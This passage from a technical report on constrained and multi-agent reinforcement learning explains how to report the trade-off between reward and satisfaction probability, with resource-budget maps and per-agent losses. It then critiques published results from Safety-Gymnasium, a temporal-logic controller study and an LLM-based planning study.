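| Carrying breakable bottles | 36,000 | 21 s | 7.3–15 s | 10.1–32.0 |
| Fruit tree with six objectives | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |

Sampling is most useful for very large models and for problems with many objectives, as the fruit tree shows. For small models with two objectives, an exact tool is usually faster and better. On one model with about 3,500 states, an exact tool took 0.1 seconds, while sampling had not finished after ten minutes.

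The quality of the curve depends on how common good policies are. In the bottle model, carrying more than one bottle at a time risks breaking one, so a good policy carries a single bottle on every trip. A policy that chooses arbitrarily in each state rarely does this. Good policies may often be rare for hard specifications too, because one bad choice can violate them.

The curve also depends on the random seed. In a racetrack model, three repetitions that differed only in the seed gave clearly different curves. Each experiment drew fewer than 10,000 of the roughly four billion policy numbers. A report based on such a method should therefore show the curve for every seed, not just an average.

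### What the curve leaves out

Even an exact curve may not be enough to choose a policy. Each point gives one satisfaction probability and one expected reward, both calculated from the start of the run assuming the planned resources. Suppose two policies earn the same expected reward and deliver a parcel with probability 0.95 when the battery holds 20 units. With 18 units, the first still succeeds with probability 0.93, but the second succeeds with probability only 0.60. Both policies lie at the same point on the curve, but an operator with an ageing battery should prefer the first.

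When a specification limits a resource such as time or energy, a planner can find the satisfaction probability for every smaller budget with little extra computation, because an efficient algorithm calculates these probabilities on the way to the full budget. It solves the problem for the smallest remaining budget first, then uses each answer to solve for the next larger one. The designer can plot the results as a map, with remaining time on one axis, remaining energy on the other and colour showing the probability of success.

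Such maps can also show whether two specifications conflict or tend to succeed together, and which one a policy favours when resources run low. With three or more resources, a two-dimensional map must leave some out, usually by showing the best or worst case over them. The designer needs to know which case is shown, since a best-case map can make a fragile policy look robust.

### Each agent's share of the loss

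A team's total reward may fall from 20 to 18 because one agent's reward drops from 10 to 8, or because one agent's reward drops from 10 to 4 while its partner's rises from 10 to 14. A curve of summed reward is identical in both cases. It also would not show that the free harvester loses nothing while the hauler bears the whole loss.

A report on a team should therefore give, for every required probability:

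- each agent's expected reward with and without the specification
- which agents carry a specification, and the satisfaction probability of each one as well as of all of them together
- whether one planner controlled every agent, and if not, how the free agents chose their policies.

The figures "without the specification" should be measured after all the agents have chosen new policies without it. If the designer removes the hauler's specification but keeps a harvester that was trained beside a cautious hauler, the comparison omits how the harvester would have changed its behavior.

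In some teams, agents have no individual rewards. The multi-agent tests in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, divide one robot's joints among several agents that share a reward. The published results give one reward and one cost for each team, but the costs could be reported separately because the problem definition gives each agent its own cost functions and limits.

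### How published results measure up

*Safety-Gymnasium* also shows the danger of using a learned policy as the unconstrained baseline. Its tables report each method's reward divided by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores safety costs. On the speed-limited tasks, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty reduced costs by 98% and reward by 45%. This is a useful comparison of two algorithms, but it gives only one point per method, at a limit on average cost. It therefore cannot show how much reward would be lost under a stricter limit, or the probability of a run without violations.

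The 45% loss is also measured against the reward PPO reached, which may be far below the best possible. On one task, in which a simple robot pushes a box, a constrained method called RCPO stayed within the cost limit and got 5.3 times PPO's reward, so PPO must have fallen well short of the best achievable reward there.

Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, come much closer to the constrained problem. They minimise an expected cost while guaranteeing a minimum probability of reaching a goal safely. Their planner allows a range of control inputs in each region of the state space, and every choice within that range preserves the guarantee. A second controller then picks cheap inputs during the run. A wider range leaves more room to save but lowers the guaranteed probability. For a car that has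 to climb out of a valley, the results were:

| Width of the range | Guaranteed probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 192.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.987 | 90.96 |
| 0.15 | 0.964 | 91.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.744 | 92.38 |

The policy in the first row maximises the guaranteed probability and ignores cost, so a cheaper policy with the same guarantee may exist, and the last 0.4 percentage points of safety may not require doubling the cost. The last two rows are worse than the second in both guaranteed probability and cost, so they would not belong on a trade-off curve. Riccardi and colleagues varied the width of the range, not the required probability, and the table has no row for the lowest possible cost without the specification.

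Runs in these experiments end at a violation, so failed runs may lower the average cost. This hardly matters in the car example, because at a guaranteed probability of 0.987 at most 1.3% of runs can fail, too few to explain a 53% reduction in cost. In another example, the cost fell by 11.6% while the guaranteed probability fell from 0.999 to 0.898. If a tenth of the runs failed early, they could account for most of that reduction. Checking this requires the share of simulated runs that reached the goal, but the table gives only the guaranteed minimum. The costs are averages over 100 simulations without confidence intervals, but Riccardi and colleagues used the same random disturbances for every setting, which makes the differences more reliable.

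In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write rules for controllers and used PRISM to check the controllers against fixed probability thresholds. The main controllers passed on 91% of unseen random grid maps, where the required probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7. Readers could easily mistake the 91% for a satisfaction probability, but it is a share of maps, not of runs.

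The experiments have no separate reward and only one set of thresholds per task, so they contain no trade-off to measure. The reporting is otherwise careful. Arya and colleagues tested on maps not used to develop the method, and they calculated upper and lower bounds on each probability instead of relying on simulation. They also compared a threshold with the best achievable value. In a version of the game Pac-Man, no controller kept the probability of being caught within the limit of 0.56 in games of 50 moves. That limit was only 0.009 above the lowest probability that any policy could achieve, so the pass rate of zero does not imply complete failure.
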